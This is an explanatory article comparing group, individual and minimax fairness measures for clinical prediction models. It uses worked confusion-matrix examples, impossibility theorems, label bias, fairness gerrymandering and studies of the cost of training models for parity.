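# Group, individual and minimax fairness measures in clinical machine learning

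## Clinical prediction models and the three kinds of fairness measure

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has, or will develop, a health outcome. Diagnostic models cover conditions the patient may already have, such as cancer in an ovarian tumour, while prognostic models cover future events, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Developers traditionally built these models with regression and increasingly use machine learning, but both methods produce a probability for each patient.

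A clinical prediction model can perform well on average but badly for some patients. In a well-known American case, a model meant to predict patients' future health needs used their health-care costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients historically had less access to care, so their costs understated how ill they were, and the model underestimated their needs compared with those of White patients. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) credits the 2019 study of that model, by Obermeyer and colleagues, with drawing attention to the fairness of clinical prediction.

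Fairness measures are meant to catch such problems. Most of them assess a model across a protected attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability. Group measures compare groups of patients, individual measures check whether similar patients get similar predictions, and minimax measures focus on the group the model serves worst. Published clinical work overwhelmingly uses group measures. Researchers have stated reasons for this more often than they have tested them.

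### From a risk estimate to an action

To act on a predicted risk, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the estimated risk above which the model flags a patient for action. In England, *Quality statement 3* (2015, updated 2025) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets the threshold for a high-intensity statin at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% or more. In the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of the current US guideline, doctors can consider treatment at a risk of 3% to just under 5%, and should consider it from 5%. The two bodies use different risk equations, so the percentages are not exactly comparable. Still, a patient with an estimated risk of 6% is below the English threshold but above both American ones, and the difference comes from clinical judgement about when treatment is worthwhile.

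Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that thresholds should always rest on medical grounds of this kind and never on whichever cut-off maximises a statistical score. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%. Of ten women who each have a 10% risk, one on average has cancer. If extensive surgery is only just worthwhile at that risk, the benefit to her must balance the harm to the other nine. A 10% threshold therefore means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. When clinicians from several countries discussed the matter, their thresholds ranged from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary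 one) to 40% (three for every two).

Once there is a threshold, every patient in a test falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. True positives have the outcome and the model flags them. False negatives have the outcome but the model misses them. False positives do not have the outcome but the model flags them, and true negatives do not have it and are not flagged. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model produced 414 true positives, 20 false negatives, 164 false positives and 296 true negatives.

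Three rates follow from these cells, each with its own denominator:

- Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. For ADNEX it is 414 out of 434, or 95%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags: 164 out of 460, or 36%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome: 414 out of 578, or 72%.

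The denominators matter a good deal in arguments about fairness. Sensitivity is calculated among patients who have the outcome and the false-positive rate among those who don't, but nobody knows the true outcome when the model makes its prediction. Positive predictive value is calculated among flagged patients, and Van Calster and colleagues consider it more clinically relevant because the doctor can see the flag. All three rates also depend on the threshold. Raising it reduces the number of flags, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate can only fall or stay the same. A gap between two groups at one threshold may shrink or grow at another.

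### A model tested on two groups

Suppose that a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients from two groups. Group A has 9,000 patients and a prevalence of 10%, prevalence being the share of a group that has the outcome. In this group the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Group B has 1,000 patients and a prevalence of 20%, and there the model has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 15%. The numbers are invented, but they produce these two confusion matrices:

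| | Group A: outcome | Group A: no outcome | Group B: outcome | Group B: no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 720 | 810 | 140 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 7,290 | 60 | 680 |
| Total | 900 | 8,100 | 200 | 800 |

Pooling the groups obscures the model's lower sensitivity in group B. Across all 10,000 patients, the model finds 860 of the 1,100 who have the outcome, a sensitivity of 78%. This is close to group A's 80% because group A supplies 900 of those 1,100 patients. Raw counts are also misleading, because the model misses more patients in group A (180) than in group B (60), even though it misses 30% of patients with the outcome in group B and 20% in group A. If the model were as sensitive in group B as in group A, it would find 20 more of group B's patients.

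Group B also has the higher false-positive rate, so the model serves it worse on both error rates. But positive predictive value is higher in group B, where 140 of the 260 flagged patients have the outcome (54%), compared with 720 of 1,530 (47%) in group A. A flag is more reliable in group B, despite the higher error rates, because the outcome is twice as common there. Someone who checked only positive predictive value would conclude that group A was the disadvantaged group.

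### Measuring a gap and training a model to remove it

Fairness research includes both measuring bias and trying to reduce it. A developer may measure a ten-percentage-point difference in sensitivity without changing the model, or may go on to use that figure as a target when trying to close the gap. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 studies published up to September 2024. Of these, 267 tried to reduce bias and the other 200 only looked for it.

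Developers can try to reduce bias at three points. Before training, they can rebalance the data, for instance by giving more weight to patients from a small group. During training, they can add a penalty for any gap between groups to the existing penalty for errors. After training, they can adjust the output, most often by setting a different threshold for each group. Liu and colleagues found that, of the 267 studies that tried to reduce bias, 176 intervened during training, 96 before it and 31 after it, with some intervening at more than one point. In the example, a lower threshold for group B would catch some of the 60 missed patients but would probably add to the 120 false positives.

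A fairness measure can be useful for checking a model even if it is a poor target for optimisation. The ten-point gap in sensitivity would close if the model found 20 more patients in group B, or if it missed another 90 in group A, which would help nobody. An auditor can use the gap to decide where to investigate, but an algorithm designed to eliminate it may do so in either way. Some objections to fairness measures apply only to their use as targets.

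### Comparing groups, comparing patients and looking at the worst-served group

A group measure compares a summary figure between groups defined by a protected attribute. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis*, describe three steps: split the patients into groups, calculate the chosen figure in each, and measure how far apart the results are. The figure might be the share of patients flagged, the sensitivity, or how well the estimated risks match actual outcomes. All the comparisons so far between groups A and B are group comparisons.

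Individual fairness means that patients who are similar for the task at hand receive similar predictions. Two people with the same symptoms, test results and history should get about the same estimated risk, whichever groups they belong to. Checking this requires a similarity measure, which is a rule for judging how alike two patients are for a given clinical task. The table above can't be used for this check because it holds only totals. The model could give very different risks to two nearly identical patients in group A without changing any cell.

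Counterfactual fairness also concerns the individual patient. It requires that, under a stated causal model, a patient's prediction would be the same if their protected attribute were different. Liu and colleagues count it as a kind of individual fairness, but Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, put causal notions in a separate family from group and individual ones. This choice affects any count of how often researchers use individual measures.

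Minimax fairness means choosing the model whose worst group error is as small as possible. If missed cases are the error that matters, the worst group error in the example is group B's 30%. Another model that missed 25% of cases in both groups would be preferable, even though it would do worse for group A. The gap between the groups does not affect the choice. Minimax fairness normally compares groups, because it uses each group's average error, although it is sometimes listed as an individual measure.

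### How far practice leans towards group measures

In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) screened more than 11,000 records and reviewed 35 studies that had tried to reduce bias in clinical algorithms. All 35 judged their success with group measures, and none used an individual or counterfactual measure. Sixteen studies compared some version of accuracy between groups, which was the most common choice, and eight compared calibration, the agreement between estimated risks and observed outcomes. All 35 used retrospective data, and none tested its method in a working clinic.

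The review's search dates and inclusion criteria limit what one can infer from its count. The search stopped at the end of November 2022, which the reviewers chose to exclude the surge of research on large language models, so the count describes the field four years ago. They also excluded studies that did not address racial or ethnic bias. Studies of racial bias tend to compare groups, while a study of whether similar patients get similar predictions need not mention race, so the screening probably removed some studies that did not fit the pattern.

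Matos and colleagues searched the literature from 2014 to October 2024 for definitions of fairness measures relevant to clinical prediction models, and extracted 63 measures from 42 papers. Sixty-one were group measures and two were individual. The group measures include worst-group recall, the lowest sensitivity in any group, which is a minimax idea. The review catalogues measures, so it is weak evidence of how often people use each one, and only 19 of the 63 were designed for health care. It also excluded fairness notions that require counterfactual predictions, so it undercounts individual measures.

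The review by Liu and colleagues is a useful check on both because it is larger than Gadhoumi's, extends almost two years later, counts studies rather than definitions, and includes counterfactual measures. Of its 467 studies, 435 (93%) used group fairness measures and 20 (4%) used individual ones, including seven that used counterfactual measures. Another 18 dealt with the fair distribution of resources, such as computing effort shared between hospitals. The Gadhoumi review therefore found no individual measures partly because of how the reviewers selected their studies, but the imbalance is real, with about twenty studies using group measures for every one that uses an individual measure.

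Gadhoumi and colleagues suggest that group measures are used more because they are more "established, interpretable, and feasible" than the alternatives and fit better with regulation. They offer this as a likely explanation and do not test it. That a measure is established explains why people keep using it, but is little reason to prefer it. The other suggested reasons are empirical claims that need separate evidence.

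The first is that group measures are easier to understand. A 2022 review, *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, describes the calculations behind two common group measures as "simple and intuitive". That is a judgement by specialists, and it doesn't show whether doctors and patients read the measures correctly.

The second claim, feasibility, has two parts. The first concerns data and modelling. Individual measures need a similarity measure that suits the clinical task, and counterfactual ones need predictions for a hypothetical version of the patient. The second concerns stability, meaning how little a figure would change if the model were built or tested on another sample of patients. Xu and colleagues argue that comparing every patient with every other may give an "unstable conclusion" when the data contain noisy or unusual cases, and that working with groups makes the analysis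 more stable. They offer no experiment to support this. It is plausible for large groups, where unusual cases average out, but much less obviously true for small ones.

The third claim is that group measures are closer to what regulators ask for. This is somewhat plausible, because anti-discrimination law names characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. But a law can forbid racial discrimination without requiring equal sensitivity, or equality on any other particular measure, across racial groups.

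## The case for comparing groups: demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration

The argument for group measures is that discrimination harms people as members of a group, which individual cases may not reveal. A health system that gives Black patients worse access to care harms many people at once. In a single patient, a risk estimate that is too low looks like ordinary error, since every model underestimates some risks and overestimates others. Only averages over many patients can show that the errors tend to disadvantage one group. Looking at one patient's score could not have revealed the fault in the model that used health-care costs as a stand-in for need.

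In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) connect this with two competing goals in anti-discrimination law. Anticlassification aims to stop decision-makers from treating an individual differently because of race or sex. Antisubordination aims to reduce inequality between groups. Group measures suit antisubordination because they measure that inequality. They are weaker evidence of whether individuals were treated differently because of race or sex, since large gaps between groups can arise with or without biased decisions.

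Comparing groups is also practical, because a hospital needs only the model's predictions, the recorded outcomes and each patient's group. *Preparing for the bedside*, an account of how a health system readied a model of postpartum depression for clinical use, compares White and non-White patients on four group measures. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) chose group measures and calibration over individual fairness for their audit of skin cancer models, because the similarity measure that individual fairness requires is hard to obtain. Paulus and Kent see more rigour in a causal definition than in group measures. Under the causal definition, otherwise similar people receive the same treatment whatever their race. But observational data can't establish causes without unverifiable assumptions, which leaves group measures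 as "deeply imperfect but ascertainable criteria".

### Five measures and three principles

Write Y = 1 for a patient who has the outcome, F = 1 for a patient whom the model flags, R for the estimated risk and G for the patient's group. P(F = 1 | G = a) is then the probability that the model flags a patient from group a. The main group measures require the following:

- Demographic parity: P(F = 1 | G = a) = P(F = 1 | G = b).
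- Equal opportunity: P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).
- Equalised odds: equal opportunity, and also P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = b).
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b).
- Calibration within groups: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every risk r and every group g.

Demographic parity requires independence, meaning that a patient's group gives no information about the prediction. It does not use the outcome, so it can be attractive when the records reflect past neglect. Conditional demographic parity requires equal shares only among patients who are alike on some legitimate factor, such as their other illnesses. Matos and colleagues consider this variant especially relevant where such factors justify different risk estimates.

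Equal opportunity and equalised odds express separation. Equal opportunity requires that group makes no difference to the prediction among patients who have the outcome. Equalised odds also requires this among patients who do not have it. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, defend separation for allocating scarce care. From the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, they conclude that patients with similar medical needs should have a similar chance of being correctly identified, whatever their background.

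Predictive parity and calibration are based on sufficiency, the principle that once the prediction is known, group adds no information about the outcome. A doctor can then read a flag, or a risk of 10%, in the same way for every patient. Calibration within groups is a stricter condition than sufficiency, as Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) point out in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. A model that estimated everyone's risk at twice its true value would satisfy sufficiency, because an estimate of 20% would mean a true risk of 10% in both groups, but it would not be calibrated in either.

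The hospital example from the previous section gives these results:

| Figure | Measure that compares it | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Demographic parity | 17% | 26% | 9 points |
| Sensitivity | Equal opportunity, equalised odds | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| False-positive rate | Equalised odds | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Positive predictive value | Predictive parity | 47% | 54% | 7 points |

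The model fails all four measures. Whether it is calibrated is unknown, because the confusion matrix records only whether a patient's estimated risk was above the threshold. To check calibration, the hospital would have to go back to those estimates, put patients with similar ones together and count the outcomes in each group.

A calibrated model can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a model correctly estimates a risk of 15% for every flagged patient in one group and 30% for every flagged patient in another. The groups' positive predictive values are then 15% and 30%.

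Equalised odds involves two gaps, which software commonly merges into one number. Matos and colleagues advise against this because the merged figure loses focus and is hard to interpret. They find it more useful to report the separate rates side by side. For example, *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, a study of an emergency department, reports an equalised-odds difference of 0.00 for White and Black patients, which counts as fair, and an equalised-odds ratio of 0.57, which counts as unfair. A reader can't reconcile the two without the underlying rates.

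Equal opportunity is weaker than equalised odds, since every model that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies equal opportunity, but the reverse does not hold. The review *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* mistakenly describes equal opportunity as the stronger of the two. Either measure becomes stricter if it must hold at every possible threshold. For equalised odds, both groups must then have the same ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes.

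### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures comes from criminal justice. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, a property called predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. A tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates when prevalence differs between groups, and in these data 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended.

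The proof needs only the confusion matrix. Take a group of N patients with prevalence p, and write TPR for sensitivity, FPR for the false-positive rate and PPV for positive predictive value. The group has TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives:

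FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova writes the last term, sensitivity, as one minus the false-negative rate, which is equivalent. In group A, p/(1 − p) is 1/9, the ratio of false to true positives is 810/720, and sensitivity is 0.8. Their product is 0.10, the false-positive rate in the table. In group B, 1/4 × 120/140 × 0.7 gives 0.15, which is also correct.

If both groups had the same PPV and the same sensitivity, the last two terms would be identical, and the false-positive rates would have to differ because p/(1 − p) differs. The only useful exception is a model with no false positives. The argument holds however the developer built the model and whether or not anyone was prejudiced.

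Suppose that the developer of the hospital's model improves group B's results until they match group A's, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Group B now has 160 true positives and 80 false positives, so its positive predictive value is 67%, compared with 47% in group A. Equalised odds holds, but the gap in predictive value has grown from 7 to 20 percentage points. If the developer instead keeps group B's sensitivity at 80% and lowers its predictive value to 47% to match group A's, the model must produce 180 false positives in group B. That is a false-positive rate of 22.5%, more than twice group A's.

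Paulus and Kent extend the point to unflagged patients. They apply a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% to groups with prevalences of 20% and 30%. Among flagged patients, 50% of the first group and about 63% of the second have the outcome. Among unflagged patients, the figures are about 6% and 10%, so being unflagged is less reassuring in the higher-prevalence group. For each result to imply the same risk in both groups, the test would need a false-positive rate of about 39% in the higher-prevalence group.

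Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds when prevalence differs between groups. In a group with prevalence p, the model flags a share of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If error rates are equal across groups, this share rises with prevalence unless TPR equals FPR, in which case the flags are unrelated to the outcome. After the first repair above, the model would flag 17% of group A and 24% of group B.

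Calibration concerns estimated risks instead of flags, so it needs its own proof. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg and colleagues, supplies one. It starts from a version of equalised odds for risk estimates: patients without the outcome must have the same average estimate, x, in both groups, and patients with it must have the same average, y. If the model is also calibrated, the average estimate in each group equals the prevalence. For groups A and B this gives two equations:

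0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The first simplifies to x = (1 − y)/9 and the second to x = (1 − y)/4. Both can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so the model must give a risk of 100% to everyone with the outcome and 0% to everyone else. Unless prediction is perfect, calibration and equal average risks are compatible only when prevalence is the same in both groups.

The theorems concern exact equality, and the conflict can be small in practice. If two groups have prevalences of 10% and 11%, and a model has equal sensitivity and equal predictive values in both, a false-positive rate of 10% in the first group implies a rate of about 11.1% in the second, a difference few hospitals would worry about. The conflict can be much larger between age groups. In the Stanford hospital records that Pfohl and colleagues used, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those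 aged 75 to 89. A model of hospital death with equal sensitivity and equal predictive values in these two groups would have a false-positive rate about seven times as high among the older patients.

### When prevalence truly differs

If a disease really is more common in one group, demographic parity is usually the wrong target. In the example, a perfect model would flag only the patients with the outcome, 10% of group A and 20% of group B. It would fail demographic parity by ten percentage points, slightly more than the imperfect model does. Equalising the shares would require flagging healthy people in group A or missing ill people in group B.

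Unequal error rates are also a doubtful sign of unfairness here. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false-positive rates generally differ when prevalences do, even if the predictions are based on good information. The rate depends partly on how many low-risk people are in the group. If the hospital tests another 800 healthy patients from group B and the model flags none of them, the group's false-positive rate falls from 15% to 7.5%, below group A's, although nothing has changed for the original patients. The paper also points out that making predictions worse for a group can sometimes lower its false-positive rate.

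Calibration is the better criterion for treatment decisions. A guideline that recommends statins at a ten-year risk of 10% works as intended only if an estimate of 10% corresponds to a 10% risk in every group. If a developer shifts one group's estimates up or down to equalise error rates, patients in that group will start treatment at an actual risk below or above the guideline's threshold.

Paulus and Kent explain why this reasoning does not apply to every medical decision. When a doctor and a patient weigh up a treatment together, both want the most accurate estimate, and neither a high nor a low figure is better. Paulus and Kent call such predictions non-polar and think fairness between groups is not the main concern there, although biased data still matter. Predictions are polar when one end of the scale is better for the patient. People want a high score if it brings an organ transplant,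 an intensive-care bed or a place on a disease-management programme, and a low score if a high one could lead to involuntary commitment or an investigation for child abuse. In these cases patients have competing claims, and how a model's errors are distributed affects whose claim succeeds.

The separation argument of Wang and colleagues applies where care is scarce. If a clinic has only 100 places, the model must rank the sickest patients highest, and calibration does not guarantee that. A model could give every patient their group's average risk, say 10% in group A and 20% in group B. It would be perfectly calibrated within both groups but could not tell patients within a group apart, and at a threshold of 15% it would flag all of group B and nobody in group A. Calibration is the first thing to check in a model that guides treatment, but where care is scarce, the sensitivity gap deserves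 at least as much attention.

### Whether the recorded outcome can be trusted

All these measures except demographic parity treat the recorded outcome as the truth. According to Matos and colleagues, the first question when choosing a measure is whether the records represent the population fairly. If they do, comparing a model's performance across groups is justified. If they contain inequities that the model should not repeat, such as unequal access to care, equal performance only reproduces them.

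The cost-based model is the clearest case of a bad label. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) compared the model's scores with patients' actual health and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. An auditor who tested the model only against recorded costs could have found it accurate for both groups. Comparing groups exposed the problem only because the study also used a more direct measure of health.

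A faulty label can greatly distort the figures in the hospital example. Suppose that 100 of the 800 patients in group B with no recorded outcome have the disease but were never tested for it, and that the model flagged 20 of them. Group B then has 300 patients with the disease, of whom the model finds 160. The model's true sensitivity in group B is 53% instead of the recorded 70%, and the gap with group A is 27 percentage points instead of 10. Demographic parity would not help group B either, because lowering its share of flags to group A's 17% would take flags away from a group in which 30% of patients are ill.

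Paulus and Kent describe two less obvious cases. Doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities partly because they look harder for them there. A model that learns from recorded diagnoses may therefore send more screening to people who already get plenty. Death in intensive care, though it seems an indisputable outcome, depends partly on how aggressively the hospital treats its patients. If patients of a certain kind mostly go to hospitals that provide poorer care or stop treatment sooner, the model will assign that kind of patient a higher risk of death, and doctors may then withdraw treatment earlier.

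A biopsy is closer to the ideal because a pathologist examines the tissue itself, but it leaves out patients who never had one. Five-year survival is another relatively reliable label. In *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024) chose equalised odds for a model of survival after removal of the bladder, because they saw no major concern about bias in the records and considered true and false positives equally important. They would not use it where the outcome itself might be biased. Their choice is reasonable, since a registry is unlikely to misrecord many deaths. But they also cite evidence that access to bladder cancer treatment, and its timing, differ by sex and race, so an accurately recorded death can still be partly the result of worse care.

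### Leaving the protected attribute out

*Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* calls removing race and sex from a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness" and judges it an ineffective way to avoid group differences, because other inputs, such as a postcode, can carry much of the same information. COMPAS did not use race as an input either.

Ravindranath, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Race, Ethnicity, and Sex on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, tested the idea on 39,090 glaucoma patients from seven American academic eye centres. Their models were meant to predict which patients would need glaucoma surgery, as 17% did. Some models excluded race, ethnicity and sex, some included them, and others were trained separately for each group. The researchers trained the models on patients from five centres, and tested them on other patients from those centres and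 on patients from the remaining two. They judged fairness by equalised odds and accuracy by the AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

At the original centres, leaving the attributes out gave better accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.82, but worse fairness. At the two outside centres, including the attributes gave better accuracy (0.73 to 0.81 at one and 0.67 to 0.70 at the other), while the effect on fairness varied between sex and race. A hospital therefore could not have learned from the original centres' results which policy would suit its own patients.

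The study is good evidence that removing an attribute does not reliably make a model fairer. It is weaker evidence about which model serves glaucoma patients best, because its outcome, surgery, is a treatment decision. Patients with equally severe disease but less access to a surgeon may have no operation on record, and equalised odds would count them as not needing one.

### Unfairness that group averages can hide

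A group measure can detect only differences between the groups that somebody has chosen to compare. Suppose that another hospital checks its model by race and by sex, and that each combination contains 100 patients with the outcome. The model flags these numbers of them:

| | Men | Women | Sensitivity by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 60 | 90 | 75% |
| Black patients | 90 | 60 | 75% |
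| Sensitivity by sex | 75% | 75% | |

A model can miss the same share of cases in each racial group and in each sex, yet miss 40% of cases among White men and Black women and only 10% among everyone else. Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit a party. It can arise unintentionally when a developer trains a model for equality on race and on sex separately.

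Broad categories can hide differences even within a single attribute such as race. *Preparing for the bedside* puts all non-White patients in one group, so good results for one minority could cancel out poor results for another. Pfohl and colleagues had the same problem with an intensive-care database from Boston, where some racial groups had so few recorded outcomes that the researchers merged them, leaving only "White" and "Other". They also object that group measures treat each racial category as a uniform population.

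Multicalibration addresses this problem by systematically checking more groups. Dominique and colleagues trace the approach to work by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2017. The auditor chooses a collection of subgroups, which may overlap, and requires the estimated risks to be approximately right in each one, so that P(Y = 1 | R = r, S) is close to r for every risk r and every subgroup S in the collection. An algorithm can repeatedly find a subgroup whose estimates are off and correct them until no sizeable error remains. In the example above, the auditor would add the four combinations of race and sex to the collection.

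Multicalibration is a group measure that answers the gerrymandering objection while still comparing groups. However, it protects only the listed subgroups, and Dominique and colleagues note that methods of this kind typically require at least tens of thousands of patients. It also controls only calibration, so by the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, subgroups with different prevalences will generally still have different error rates.

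Dominique and colleagues used a newer test that doesn't need a list of subgroups. The auditor splits the audit data into two parts, trains auxiliary models on one part to predict where the audited model's risk estimates are wrong, and uses the other part to check whether those errors occur. If they do, and are larger than a chosen tolerance, at least one subgroup is miscalibrated, and the auditor can look at which patient characteristics drive the result. The researchers applied the test to leading skin cancer models, including the winner of an international competition in 2020, and found that the models often overestimated risk and had calibration problems on new data.

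Even this test needs patients from the subgroup in question. One of the two datasets contained 603 images, 95 of which showed a melanoma. So few images came from people with darker skin that the researchers examined only the two lightest of the six standard skin types, and the audit produced no results for darker-skinned patients in that dataset. The reply to gerrymandering therefore solves the problem of definition in principle, but there may be too little data to apply it.

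### What training for parity costs

The objections so far concern using group measures to check a model. Training a model to satisfy them raises a further problem, which Pfohl and colleagues studied on an unusually large scale, using records of 198,644 patients at Stanford, about 8.1 million people in an American insurance database and 26,170 intensive-care patients in Boston. The outcomes included death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, and the protected attributes were age, sex and, where available, race and ethnicity. In total, the study covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

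For each combination, the researchers first trained an ordinary neural network. They then retrained it to minimise a combined quantity:

prediction error + λ × departure from parity

The parameter λ sets the weight given to departures from parity. When λ is zero, the model is the ordinary one. The researchers tried ten values between 0.001 and 10 for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, measuring the departure in two ways for each.

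The ordinary models performed much better for some groups than for others. For readmission at Stanford, the AUROC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. The models' calibration errors were small in every group, however, as the incompatibility theorems would predict for models trained only to predict well.

With the penalty in place, the models usually moved closer to parity, but performance within the groups nearly always fell. For equal opportunity and equalised odds, a heavier penalty steadily worsened performance in all groups, with few exceptions, and the estimates generally became less well calibrated. The groups that the method was supposed to help did worse too, which goes beyond the familiar complaint that levelling down achieves equality by making only the better-served group worse off. For readmission at Stanford, the heaviest penalty for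 unequal opportunity between men and women even increased the departure from parity, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

Demographic parity had more varied effects: sometimes performance hardly changed, and for some groups it improved. The AUROC for readmission among Black patients at Stanford rose from 0.66 to 0.69 with a fairly heavy penalty. This exception is not strong evidence that the method helps, because the test set contained only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted.

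Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may exaggerate the loss in performance, and that methods which impose parity as a constraint might do better. They also tested only neural networks. But the same pattern appeared across three very different databases and many outcomes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one hospital's data. This is a good reason not to make equalised odds a routine training target, but it is not an argument against measuring the gaps. Pfohl and colleagues accept group measures for auditing, provided the auditor relates them to the effects of the care the model triggers.

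The later bladder cancer study looks more encouraging. Carbunaru and colleagues had 16,481 patients, of whom 75% died within five years. They measured fairness by an equalised-odds ratio, on which 1 means equal error rates, and accuracy by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Their ordinary model had a ratio of 0.619 and an F1 score of 0.860. They tried one correction at each stage of development:

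| Model | Equalised-odds ratio | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.619 | 0.860 |
| Before training: removing correlations with sex and race | 0.750 | 0.861 |
| During training: imposing a fairness constraint | 0.667 | 0.861 |
| After training: separate thresholds for each group | 0.750 | 0.847 |

Two of the three corrections brought the error rates closer together without lowering the F1 score. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, but the uncorrected model barely distinguished between patients. At its threshold of 50%, it predicted death for 97% of those who died and 83% of those who survived. A rule that predicted death for everyone would have an F1 score of about 0.85 and a perfect equalised-odds ratio of 1. Both figures are better than those of the model with separate thresholds, although doctors would learn nothing about any patient from the rule.

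## The case for individual fairness: similar patients, similar predictions

Doctors treat individual patients, but group measures describe averages, which can be equal even when individuals are treated arbitrarily. In the hospital example, the model finds 80% of the cases in group A and 70% of those in group B. The hospital could close this gap by flagging a random third of the 740 unflagged patients in group B. This would catch about 20 of the 60 missed cases, raising the group's sensitivity to 80% and satisfying equal opportunity. But whether a sick patient in group B was flagged would then depend partly on chance, and about 227 more healthy patients would be flagged too.

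Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe several cases in which demographic parity holds but the result is "blatantly unfair" to individuals. In one, an employer interviews enough minority candidates but takes little care to invite the best of them, and when those interviewed do badly, this seems to justify hiring fewer. In another, the most talented students in one culture go into engineering while those in another go into finance, so a recruiter who looks only at finance students misses the first culture's most talented students. A disease-management programme could make a similar mistake if it gave a minority its full share of places but chose the patients who would benefit least.

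In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to models that miss disease on chest X-rays from under-served patients. They see no sense in raising a patient's estimated probability of pneumonia simply because of the patient's group. In *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) link individual measures to clinical ethics, which guides decisions about a single patient, and group measures to population ethics, which guides hospital managers and public health officials. They think it would be unethical to ignore either.

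Binns (2019) points out in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that even an individually fair model generalises, because it gives the same estimate to everyone with the same recorded features. This makes predictions consistent between patients, but a doctor still has to notice what is unusual about each patient and consider facts that the model doesn't have.

### The similarity condition

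Dwork and colleagues turn this demand into a rule about pairs of patients. For patients x and x′, the similarity measure gives a distance d(x, x′), which is 0 if they are the same for the task at hand and grows as they differ. The model f gives each of them a prediction, and D(f(x), f(x′)) is the distance between those predictions. The model is individually fair if every pair satisfies

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

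Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The constant L limits how quickly predictions may change as patients become less alike. The original version omits L, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Later work often includes it, as Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) do in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*.

Suppose cardiologists use symptoms, heart tracings and blood tests to rate the distance between patients with chest pain on a scale from 0 to 1. They rate two men as 0.05 apart, so with L at 1, the limit on D is 0.05. If the model estimates a risk of 18% for one and 22% for the other, D is 0.04 and the pair passes. If the second estimate is 30%, D is 0.12 and the pair fails. Setting L to 3 would raise the limit to 0.15, and the pair would pass. For two patients at a distance of 0.9, the condition hardly restricts the model.

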